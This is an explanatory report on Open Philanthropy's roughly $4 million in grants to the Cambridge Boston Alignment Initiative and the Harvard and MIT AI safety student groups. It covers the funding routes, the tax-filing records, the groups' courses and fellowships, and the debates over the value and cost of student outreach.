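# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT

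## Who was funded, and how much they received

Open Philanthropy directed about $3.8 million to AI safety work among students in the Boston area between August 2022 and December 2024. The American grantmaker, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives mainly on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety here means research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Alignment, the technical part of that work, aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

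Nearly all of the money went through one small nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), and most of it was for two student groups, one at Harvard and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Open Philanthropy classifies almost all of these grants as capacity building, also called field-building, which is spending to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than to fund the work itself.

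### The student groups and CBAI

Harvard students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in the spring of 2022 to steer undergraduates towards careers in technical AI safety. By March 2023, when the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, wrote about the group, it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and a fellowship programme for roughly 50 more students. The fellowship was a weekly reading group for newcomers that lasted most of a semester. HAIST was later renamed the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Open Philanthropy's records list it under the old name in November 2023 and the new one in October 2024.

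The MIT group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), also began in 2022. MAIA describes itself as a club for people worried about human extinction due to AI, and says it has hundreds of members. Its faculty adviser is the physicist Max Tegmark. The two groups have been close from the start, and organisers of both wrote a joint account of their early progress, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

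CBAI was the last of the three groups to form. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Xander Davies and a fourth founder, who signed as Alexandra, launched it in December 2022 with a short post, *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. They wanted more talented researchers working on risks from AI, and planned to support research, outreach and what they called infrastructure around Boston. They were already working with HAIST and MAIA and preparing a winter machine learning bootcamp. They listed office space first among the things the area lacked. Within three months, Open Philanthropy was funding bootcamps and an office for CBAI.

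The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2025), a state filing, lists CBAI as a Delaware corporation with its main office on Church Street in Cambridge. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised it as a tax-exempt public charity in November 2023, according to Holdings' nonprofit profile, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*. By then CBAI had been receiving grants for most of a year.

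CBAI supports the student groups mainly as their fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a group that is not itself a charity. Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, a listing on a website that compiles data about US funders, calls the arrangement "Model A". Under this model, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which holds the money, employs any staff and is legally responsible for what the project does. A grant "for MAIA" is therefore a grant to CBAI for a specified purpose. CBAI also offers the groups administrative support, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, its own profile on the funding platform Manifund. MAIA calls CBAI its parent organisation.

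### What it means to "recommend" a grant

In its grant entries, Open Philanthropy almost always writes that it "recommended" a grant rather than that it gave money. This is because its usual practice, according to its *Governance* page, is to recommend grants to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor permanently gives up the money and keeps only the right to advise on where it goes next. The charity makes the grant in its own name and nearly always follows the donor's advice.

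Open Philanthropy can pay a grant from its own charity, or recommend it to Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, or to the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a "social welfare organization" under US tax law, which may lobby more freely than a charity can. Tuna chairs the Good Ventures board and Moskovitz sits on it, according to the foundation's *Our structure and leadership*. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* profile lists both as directors of the Action Fund, alongside Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger and Holden Karnofsky. Tax records would therefore show three separate funders for CBAI, although one grantmaking staff chose to fund it.

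Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?* reports that Good Ventures funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023. Open Philanthropy's grants to CBAI that year came to about $2.2 million, equal to only about 0.4% of that figure.

### The grants

The first grant predates CBAI. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The Centre was to rent and refurbish a temporary office for HAIST for one year. This grant came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, while the grants to CBAI came from its capacity-building programme.

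Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish short entries for individual grants, such as Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* entry for a 2024 workshop and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* entry for the first large grant to HAIST. The months of two early grants come from Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's records. Its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* page dates the bootcamp grant to January 2023, and the site dates the field-building grant to March. Two dates in the table are approximate because they are based on the funder's notes about which earlier grant a new one follows.

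| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism | One-year office for HAIST | $250,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2023 | CBAI | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, and a student research programme (two grants) | $284,629 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | CBAI | Office for MAIA | $143,751 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | CBAI | Outreach and education, including support for both student groups | $387,741 | Open Philanthropy |
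| 2023, after February | CBAI | Office for HAIST | $151,678 | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 | CBAI | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups | $38,220 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023, after August | CBAI | Workshop for organisers | $66,950 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | CBAI | HAIST's education and outreach | $550,000 | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | CBAI | MAIA's operating costs and office | $612,470 | Good Ventures |
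| July 2024 | CBAI | Workshop for organisers | $78,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | CBAI | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | $1,170,000 | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | CBAI | Cybersecurity bootcamp | $42,807 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | CBAI | Summer research fellowship | $350,000 | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | CBAI | Conference | $140,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Grants to CBAI came to $2,235,439 in 2023 and $1,290,807 in 2024, for a total of $3,526,246. Including the 2022 office grant, the total is $3,776,246, and the two grants of May 2025 bring it to $4,266,246.

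Five of the grants to CBAI in 2023 and 2024 were only for the student groups HAIST (or AISST), MAIA or both. They total $2,627,899, about 75% of the two-year total. That share is a minimum, because the field-building grant of March 2023 also included some support for the groups, and Open Philanthropy did not publish how much. If all of that grant had gone to them, the share would be about 86%.

A typical grant entry is two sentences long and gives the recipient, amount, purpose and programme. Apart from the 2022 office grant, none of the entries for 2022 to 2024 gives the period the money was supposed to cover. The entries also leave out budgets, the number of staff or students, the reason for choosing the grantee, and what result would count as success. For example, the entry for HAIST's education and outreach gives the amount, $550,000, but not whether it was for rent, salaries, food or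 stipends.

The large grants of late 2023, one to each group, total $1,162,470. The joint grant of October 2024, made ten or eleven months later, is for $1,170,000, less than 1% more. These amounts and dates strongly suggest an annual renewal at a flat rate, which would put the combined cost of the two groups at a little under $1.2 million a year, but Open Philanthropy's entries do not confirm this.

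### Checking the total against tax filings

US nonprofits report the grants they make each year on a tax return, usually Form 990, so there is a second record of the same money. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc* profile, which draws on those returns, lists nine payments to CBAI in 2023 and 2024, totaling $3,527,084. This is $838 more than the total of the published grants.

The payments agree well with the published grants, but less exactly than the totals make it look. Only some payments match a published grant, or a set of them, to the dollar.

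| Payer | Year filed | Amount filed | Published grants | Amount published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023 | $550,000 | HAIST, November 2023 | $550,000 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2024 | $1,849,420 | MAIA (December 2023), second organisers' workshop, both groups (October 2024) | $1,849,420 |
| Good Ventures Foundation | 2024 | $151,678 | HAIST office | $151,678 |
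| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2023 | $38,220 | First organisers' workshop | $38,220 |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2023 and 2024 | $937,766 (five payments) | Bootcamps and research programme, MAIA office, field-building, third workshop, cybersecurity bootcamp | $936,928 |

The match in the second row is inferred. The community foundation gives the purpose of its payment only as "Sciences", but three separate grants would be unlikely to add up to exactly that amount by chance.

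The amounts in the last row agree in total but not individually. The largest gap is for the cybersecurity bootcamp, which is $42,807 in Open Philanthropy's record but $180,000 in the Action Fund's 2024 return and in Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* profile. The return lists no payment labeled as being for a MAIA office or the 2024 workshop, but it does list $33,620 for "university organizing", which matches no published grant. Perhaps the Action Fund combined several grants under one label, or Open Philanthropy changed some amounts after publishing them. Either way, the total of about $3.5 million is reliable, though the split between the smaller projects is uncertain.

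The route of the money also changed over time, and CBAI's legal status is a likely reason. Most of the grants from early 2023 went through the Action Fund. The community foundation's first payment was for a grant that Good Ventures dates to November 2023, the month the IRS recognised CBAI as a charity. US law requires extra oversight when a donor-advised fund pays an organisation that is not a recognised charity, so waiting for the ruling would have been simpler.

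### CBAI's dependence on one funder

According to CBAI's accounts on Grantable, its revenue was $1,497,763 in 2023 and $1,968,408 in 2024, and it spent about $1.1 million each year. Its assets rose from $374,343 to $1,361,474 during 2024, as one would expect if a grant of $1.17 million arrived in the autumn and the groups had spent little of it by December.

The payments in the last table account for almost all of CBAI's revenue. The payments filed for 2023, plus the money for HAIST's office (which Good Ventures Foundation filed under 2024), total $1,497,664. CBAI's 2023 revenue was $99 more. The other payments filed for 2024 exceed CBAI's revenue for that year by about $61,000, and the odd $180,000 entry for the cybersecurity bootcamp may well be the cause. CBAI may also have received gifts too small to identify from these totals, but Open Philanthropy was effectively its only source of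 income in its first two years, and the student groups depended on that funding through CBAI.

Trevor Levin, one of CBAI's founders, joined Open Philanthropy in June 2023, according to its staff page *Trevor Levin*, and is now a program officer there for AI governance and policy. That page and its current version, Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*, both place his work at CBAI before he took that job. But CBAI's tax return for 2024 lists him as its secretary, unpaid and working one hour a week, and a filing received by the California Secretary of State on 21 January 2025 still listed him in that office. He was thus an officer of CBAI and an employee of Open Philanthropy in a year when Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.3 million to CBAI.

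Levin has worked on US AI policy at Open Philanthropy, while the grants to CBAI came from a different team, the capacity-building programme. No public record shows him taking part in a decision about CBAI. Grantmakers in small fields often hire from the organisations they fund. Normally the employee stays out of the decision and the funder says so. Open Philanthropy may have kept Levin out of its decisions about CBAI, but it did not say so in its published entries for the 2024 grants.

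### The handover to Kairos

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it was closing its funding programme for university groups and passing most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and supports people entering the field. Open Philanthropy had earlier granted Kairos $886,285, according to Good Ventures' records, for advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups.

Open Philanthropy gave practical reasons. It prefers to move its small-grant programmes to other organisations where it can, but had not previously seen a clear candidate for this one. It thought student organisers do better with more active support than it had been giving, and that Kairos could provide it. It said its view of the value of student groups had not changed.

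In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos said the new fellowship replaced two older schemes: its own mentoring programme and Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, which had paid for student organisers and their groups. Kairos promised similar funding levels and a broadly similar bar for entry. BERI, an outside charity, would act as fiscal sponsor for groups without their own legal entity and give organisers a card with a spending limit.

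It is unclear whether this covered Harvard and MIT, because Open Philanthropy wrote "most" groups and did not name the exceptions. The evidence suggests that the Boston groups were exceptions. They already had a fiscal sponsor in CBAI, one of the things Pathfinder set out to provide, and their money had come as large grants to CBAI, not through the scheme that Pathfinder replaced. MAIA still says on its website, in a version that must date from after the name change in November 2025, that it gets its funding from Coefficient Giving and that CBAI supports both it and AISST. If the October 2024 grant was for one year, it would have run out at about that time, and MAIA's statement would imply a newer grant. But the club may also have still been spending the old money. For AISST the only evidence is indirect. It shares a sponsor with MAIA, and the last large grant was to the two groups together.

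CBAI has moved towards running its own research programmes. The $350,000 grant of May 2025 was for a summer fellowship in which participants work with established AI safety researchers. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, CBAI announced plans for several fellowship rounds a year, a cohort twice as large and a team four times the size. It spent $1.1 million in 2024 and will need a good deal more to carry out this plan. Tax filings appear after a long delay, so they will not show for some time whether the extra money comes from Coefficient Giving or a new funder.

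## What the money paid for

The student groups were already running large programmes when CBAI received its first grant in January 2023. Over three months in autumn 2022, HAIST and MAIA grew from one group of about 15 students, who met weekly to read alignment papers, into two organisations with an introductory course, a research scheme, retreats and guest talks. The only published Open Philanthropy grant for the groups that semester was for HAIST's office. However, later grants largely funded the same activities, and the organisers described that first semester in unusual detail, including what went badly.

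### Autumn 2022

The largest programme was the intro fellowship, a reading group for newcomers. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 groups of roughly ten. Near the end of term, when the organisers wrote *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, about 60 people (46% of those enrolled) were still attending. They ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers in mathematics and computer science.

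Two smaller reading groups on AI governance, the laws and institutions that might keep AI development safe, kept 14 of their 15 members. That is too few people for a fair comparison with the main course, and a commenter from Stanford suspected that most members were already interested in governance when they joined.

The groups matched 20 undergraduates and graduate students with research mentors and held two retreats. The retreats drew 85 different people, but fewer than 85 were students, because the figure includes discussion leaders, mentors and guests from AI companies, nonprofits and Open Philanthropy. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several gave them most of their time.

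*Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the post that introduced HAIST earlier in 2022, presented it as a research-focused group and offered to pay researchers to advise projects of one to three students. The organisers had planned to spend more time on research and machine learning skills that autumn, but they made the introductory course their main focus when more strong applicants applied than they expected.

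### How the intro fellowship worked

Sam Marks, who organised the fellowship, adapted it from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a published curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Ngo's curriculum had seven weekly 90-minute meetings. The Boston version had ten two-hour meetings, and participants did all the reading during the meetings, with food provided.

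Doing the readings during meetings nearly doubled the meeting time, from 10.5 hours to 20, but eliminated homework. The organisers thought participants understood the readings much better, perhaps because nobody was rushing to finish them beforehand. Discussions also improved, since everyone had just read the text. The longer meetings did not seem to tire people out.

The organisers also revised the reading list as they went. If the groups that met early in the week got little from a text, the organisers looked for a clearer one before the other groups met. Sometimes they gave different groups different readings to see which worked better.

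All but one of the reading-group facilitators had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and some were full-time researchers. The organisers said these facilitators improved the teaching and made the programme look serious. Their research experience is the hardest part of the model to copy. Other groups can use the same curriculum, but an organiser from the University of Southern California commented that nobody in the group there had comparable research experience.

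Much of the design has lasted. The AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* page for spring 2026 describes an eight-week course with two-hour meetings and a free meal. It reports over a hundred applicants each semester and places for about half of them, though these figures may be a couple of years old, because the page lists no other course after autumn 2023. According to the team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* page, a companion course on policy has also had over 100 applicants and accepted about half.

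MAIA's course now also runs for eight weeks. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page for autumn 2026 describes groups of about ten with two facilitators each and no work outside the meetings. MIT students get preference, but anyone can apply.

### Why the organisers wanted offices

The organisers based their case for paying for offices largely on the difference between the Harvard and MIT groups in that first semester. HAIST had an office, where it held almost all its meetings. Members went there to work, and newcomers met more experienced people at weekly socials. MAIA had no office and met in classrooms scattered around MIT. Its programmes lost participants at a significantly higher rate than HAIST's. The organisers made finding MAIA a space a top priority and planned to open an office for it in February 2023.

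An office may well have helped, but this comparison cannot show how much. The organisers suggested three other possible reasons for the losses at MIT: its programmes started later, fewer groups of friends joined together, and MIT students may dislike reading groups. MAIA was also slow to offer advanced meetings to its keenest members. Any of these could explain part of the gap. The size of the gap is also unknown, because the organisers did not give separate figures for the two universities.

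A better test would be to compare retention at MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) before and after it got an office, but its current site gives only totals of more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people in its Slack community. The office is now one of the main benefits of membership. Members can use it at any hour, and they also get computing power and research tools. They need not be MIT students, but they must have finished the introductory course or have equivalent experience, and pass an application that takes about an hour.

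### What went wrong

The organisers thought they had put too much effort into newcomers and too little into students who were already committed. The research programme started only in late October, and most of its students did little research. Existing members had few options beyond the weekly members' meeting and the end-of-term retreats. Most were too busy for the research programme, and the organisers had set such a high bar for facilitators that few students could lead a reading group.

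The course also reached its most popular material too late. Many participants said their favourite part was recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but this came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. The groups had advertised mainly to students with technical backgrounds, so some of the students they most wanted may have left just before the material they would have liked best.

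One organiser guessed in the comments that there were six to ten student research projects, each with one to three students, almost none of whom had done research before. The organiser thought the value was mostly in what the students learned, except in a few projects where the mentor had in effect taken on a research assistant for work already under way. The organiser had pitched some of the projects to students as "likely not useful for alignment".

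According to the same comment, many of the students who joined the research programme were excited about AI but did not care much about safety. The organiser thought it worth trying to persuade them, but did not want to spend the groups' resources teaching machine learning to people who would then make AI more capable.

### Bootcamps and workshops for organisers

CBAI's bootcamps face this problem directly because they teach machine learning. The first, planned for January 2023, was for students interested in AI safety who had little experience with machine learning. Kuhan and colleagues based it on the curriculum of MLAB, a bootcamp run by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

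The current version is the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment (CAMBRIA), which CBAI and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) run together outside term time. It uses the curriculum of ARENA, another AI safety training programme, and aims to teach students to reproduce a machine learning paper in code. MAIA says the only prerequisites are Python programming and introductory linear algebra. The skills the bootcamp teaches are just as useful for building more powerful AI as for making it safer, so its value for safety depends heavily on who attends and what they do next.

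CBAI's workshops for organisers were meant to help AI groups at other universities. In 2022 one of the Boston organisers' priorities was to share their curricula and other resources with such groups, and organisers elsewhere were already asking them for advice. Open Philanthropy then funded three multi-day workshops. The third grant has a broader title, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Research and Governance Workshop 2024*, but the same stated purpose. There is no public record of how many organisers attended any of the three workshops or which universities they came from.

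### Retreats and the 2025 conference

The Harvard and MIT groups still hold joint weekend retreats every semester, and students from other universities come too. The news page of CAIAC, an AI safety student group at Columbia University, describes one held in Essex, Massachusetts, in April 2025. The Columbia students met the hosts and groups from Boston University and Georgia Tech. They heard talks by two professors and by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

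*Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) is a Carnegie Mellon University student's diary of the retreat in late March 2026. On the first evening, Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance of AI killing more than a billion people under various conditions, such as different kinds of regulation. The next day was full of talks, small-group discussions and private conversations, and the student stayed up thinking and talking until five in the morning.

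Many speakers suggested that AI could automate their own research within two or three years, which would leave little time to work on safety. This was awkward for the student, who wanted an academic career and distrusted AI companies. The student argued about it with other participants on the bus back and went home taking the prospect more seriously, but still planned to go to graduate school and still wanted strong regulation. Other retreats may have been quite different, but the diary shows that students at this one were also considering how soon powerful AI might arrive and where they should work.

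CBAI ran its 2025 conference jointly with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The centre had already worked with AISST that spring on a series of one-hour talks for people with a Harvard ID. The centre's *BKC x AISST Event Series* (2025) lists talks on subjects well beyond catastrophic risk, including whether an AI could be a legal person, whether free speech law protects what chatbots write, and how Estonia built its digital government.

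### Research by members

Members of the student groups have published a lot of research, but it is hard to tell from the totals how much the groups themselves contributed. The AI Safety Student Team (AISST)'s *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) reports more than 24 papers and policy works by members since 1 June of that year. Some undergraduates played leading roles. Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper arguing that outside auditors need deeper access to AI models than typing in questions and reading the answers. Cole Salvador wrote a report proposing that large AI projects should need a government regulator's permission to proceed. Gabe Wu and Nikola Jurković, who led AISST at the time, surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates about AI and found that 40% thought reducing the risk of extinction from it should be a global priority.

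The list also includes work by established researchers. Nine of the roughly 25 works it describes had Sam Marks or Claudio Mayrink Verdun as an author. Marks, who had organised the intro fellowship in 2022, was by then a safety researcher at Anthropic. Verdun was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, and three of his papers were about medical scans. AISST notes that many members arrive already able to do research. The total of 43 papers on MIT AI Alignment's site covers alumni as well as current members, so it may also include work by established researchers.

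### CBAI's research fellowships

CBAI's own fellowships pay people to do research full time. This avoids one of the main problems of the 2022 programme, in which students had to fit their projects around courses. The first round, in summer 2025, had up to 15 places and paid each fellow $8,000 for two months, plus help towards housing. If Open Philanthropy's $350,000 grant covered the whole cost and CBAI filled every place, the round cost about $23,000 per fellow.

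The second round ran for ten weeks from February 2026, again with up to 15 places and a stipend of $8,000. The announcement, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, also promised housing, weekday meals and up to $10,000 of computing for each fellow. Mentors came from institutions including Harvard, MIT, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and policy institutes, and gave one or two hours a week. CBAI employed two research managers, one for technical work and one for governance, to provide further support.

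CBAI raised the stipend to $10,000 for nine weeks for summer 2026, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website. *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, an events page on the AI Safety Tracker, lists 30 places. That would be twice as many as in the first cohort, as CBAI had planned.

CBAI reports good results from the first cohort. Some fellows joined Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, or Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Others started their own research group or presented reports to policymakers in Washington. CBAI also says that fellows were "accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR", two of the leading machine learning conferences. In a job advertisement, it described the NeurIPS paper more specifically as a spotlight at a workshop on interpretability. Workshops are usually easier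 to get into than the main conference, though a spotlight means the organisers singled the paper out.

CBAI does not say how many fellows did each of these things. The cohort had at most 15 fellows, so three taking research jobs would be at least a fifth of it, a much stronger result than one. The only proportion CBAI gives is that about half the fellows received funding to continue their research for another one to four months. CBAI's own programme paid for the extra time, so this suggests only that CBAI itself thought their projects were worth continuing.

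## The case for paying for student outreach, and the case against

Supporters of the grants argue that AI safety has too few people. When HAIST's founders announced the group in 2022, they said the field had room for many more researchers and that undergraduates with technical training were especially well placed to join it. They drew their programmes as a funnel that produced more safety researchers. Kuhan and the other founders of CBAI thought students "can quickly start doing valuable work" on AI risks, and that Boston was a particularly important place to build a community of them.

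Most students in the groups' first research programme did little research that semester, so the programme offers little evidence for the "quickly" part of the claim. A few undergraduates have since led published work, so the claim seems true of some students but probably not of the typical reading group member.

### The multiplier argument

Asya, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, makes a fuller case in an essay about the team's work. If someone who could do useful safety research spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do it too, and the friend spends a whole career on it, the first person has nearly doubled their impact. The same reasoning applies to money. A research grant pays for a year or two of work, while a course that changes a student's plans might lead to decades of it.

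The argument depends on persuasion working, and Asya thinks it works reliably. The essay's evidence comes from surveys and from the stories of people whose work Asya admires, two of whom were involved in HAIST. Adam joined its reading group, made most of his close friends there, and met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a HAIST retreat. He then entered MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and went on to work at Redwood. Gabe began with a weekly dining-hall discussion at Harvard before HAIST existed, later became HAIST's director, and joined OpenAI.

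These stories show how a group can affect a career, but not how often it does, because Asya chose people who had succeeded. They also don't show what those people would have done without a group. Adam had believed from an early age that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, although he had not expected it in his lifetime, so he may have needed encouragement more than persuasion.

Asya also thinks in-person programmes can work well without being exceptionally good, because they put students among others at the same stage, and a career change that had seemed abstract starts to look possible. If that is right, the case for student groups in particular is stronger, since students with little experience run most of them.

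Asya is on the team that makes these grants and so has an interest in the conclusion, but is fairly open about the uncertainty. In 2021 Asya thought capacity building had several times the impact of Open Philanthropy's technical grants, perhaps ten times. Asya writes that technical opportunities have improved since then and that there is no rigorous way to compare the two. The essay also lists ways outreach can do harm, such as misrepresenting important ideas or giving influence to people who make the field worse. HAIST's founders worried that students they introduced to AI might go on to build dangerous systems.

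Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. It is hard to argue that a field turning away so many applicants badly needs more beginners. Supporters can answer that outreach helped produce those applicants, and that the field is now short of people who can run things. Asya argues that many recent hires at research organisations would do more good by founding or helping to lead training programmes. But a shortage of leaders is a weaker reason to pay for introductory courses than the one HAIST's founders gave in 2022.

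### Attention to present harms

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported that wealthy technology donors were recruiting students at elite universities to fight rogue AI. "The conversation is just hijacked," said Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on the ethics of AI. Gebru and other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as racial discrimination in mortgage lending and the use of artists' work without payment, and from calls to fix them.

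This objection can hold even if the larger risks are real. Students have limited time, and a donor who pays for dinners, retreats and an office makes one cause much easier to join than its rivals. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024) something similar about policy in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. He said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views might be heard there without them.

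Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Tiku that present harms deserve a robust response, but argued that both they and the larger risks arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intend. Open Philanthropy had funded work on the larger risks partly because others neglected them as speculative, as many had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus. In a later public reply, it compared the two concerns to rising seas and bad weather, both effects of climate change. People who worry about one do not usually regard the other as a distraction.

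The comparison holds for research, where the same technique might help with both problems. It holds less well for students' time, because hours spent on one problem can't be spent on the other. Levine's point about neglect is also weaker now that so many people apply to work on AI safety.

Tiku's main example was Stanford, and she named Harvard and MIT only in a list of campuses with AI safety groups. The closest evidence from Harvard is about its undergraduate effective altruism group, which is separate from HAIST but shared members with it. Zazie Huml, a board member, told Scott and Wall-Feng in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* that the group had been "only focused on longtermism and AI". (Longtermism is the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in what we do now.) The group's introductory course also covered global health, but Huml found no major initiative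 on it. Huml later got the group's support to lead several global health projects, so AI had only partly displaced other causes.

### Academic vetting

Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped design a course there on human extinction, objected to how the field checks its ideas. Its writers post drafts on online forums and revise them in response to comments. Edwards liked how readable the results were but thought the process skipped expert scrutiny. He told Tiku it was "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Open Philanthropy had also funded Edwards, giving him and a colleague more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

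Shazeda Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied the same culture. In a talk summary posted by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they describe a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at its forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

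This is a more serious problem than slow or informal publishing. If the same network introduces students to an idea, pays them to work on it and then judges the results, the students' agreement is poor evidence that the idea is right. A critic can accept every paper and still worry about who never joined or who left.

Researchers in the field say that academic review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers before review, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. But working apart from universities has drawbacks. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Transformer's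 criticism is somewhat more credible because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Edwards and Ahmed's team were both describing the field in general, and their criticism only partly fits the Boston groups. HAIST's early meetings mixed research papers with posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where writers must first win the trust of existing members. But PhD students led most of HAIST's reading groups, MAIA has a physics professor as its adviser, and members of both groups publish academic papers. Stanford's group was more closed at the start. Its founder, Gabriel Mukobi, wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

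In Boston, interpretability is a good test of the complaint because it was the most popular part of the 2022 course and is the subject of CBAI's current bootcamp. Students who learn it only from the field's own curricula could easily repeat old work, but a mentor in a university department makes that less likely.

### The size of the grants

Tiku reported that undergraduates on Open Philanthropy's fellowship for student organisers could earn up to $80,000 a year. The fellowship also offered them $14,500 towards health insurance and a yearly budget of up to $100,000 for their group. Most student clubs run on volunteers and very little money.

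In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, called his own pay "outrageous". He did not think it made him take the role more seriously, and he doubted that it made other organisers work much longer. He wrote that most of them came from wealthy families, and proposed paying only those who needed the money or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour. The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that pay had once made it possible to run a group instead of working part-time jobs. That reply also supports Banerjee's proposal to pay only organisers who need the money.

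Open Philanthropy answered Tiku on an online forum for effective altruists. It accepted that it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI over eight years, on a fairly broad definition, but said that under 5% had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That would be less than $25 million. The $80,000 was a full-time rate for a student taking a year off to organise in an expensive city, and most organisers received far less. Nearly all groups also had budgets well below $100,000. Open Philanthropy gave one American group's budget as typical:

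| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 |
| Digital services | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,500 |

The Harvard and MIT groups were already exceptions when Open Philanthropy wrote this. Earlier that year, it had recommended $143,751 for MAIA's office alone, about 19 times the typical budget. Its published grants for student work in Boston up to March 2023 came to about $1.07 million. If all of that counts as student activity, it was at least 4% of the total for such work worldwide, when Open Philanthropy was supporting dozens of groups.

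The gap grew within five months of the reply, when HAIST received a single grant of $550,000 and MAIA received one of $612,470, according to Good Ventures. These grants were 73 and 82 times the typical budget, respectively. The multiples overstate the difference, because the typical budget excludes rent and salaries and the MAIA grant was partly for an office. The funder also did not publish how long either grant was meant to last.

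Rent can be roughly subtracted from MAIA's grant by assuming that its earlier office grant covered one year. If the new grant also covered one year, about $469,000 was left for everything else, or 62 times the typical budget. If it covered two years, about $162,000 a year was left, or 22 times the typical budget. The joint renewal came less than a year later, which makes one year more likely. Rent explains even less of the Harvard group's grant, because the stated purpose of the $550,000 was education and outreach, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a separate grant to lease the office.

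So the reply was probably accurate about most student groups, and it was limited to "nearly all" of them, but it doesn't justify the spending in Boston. A better defence is that these two groups did far more than a typical club. Their first introductory course alone enrolled about 130 people, and each group eventually had its own office. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that was worth over a million dollars a year without seeing the groups' budgets.

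### How the groups presented themselves

HAIST and MAIA recruited selectively and said so publicly. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organisers attributed their success partly to reaching "the most promising students with technical backgrounds". They advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes and asked well-connected members to message their friends. They adapted their wording to each audience, but mainly presented AI safety as full of interesting technical problems that also happened to be extremely important.

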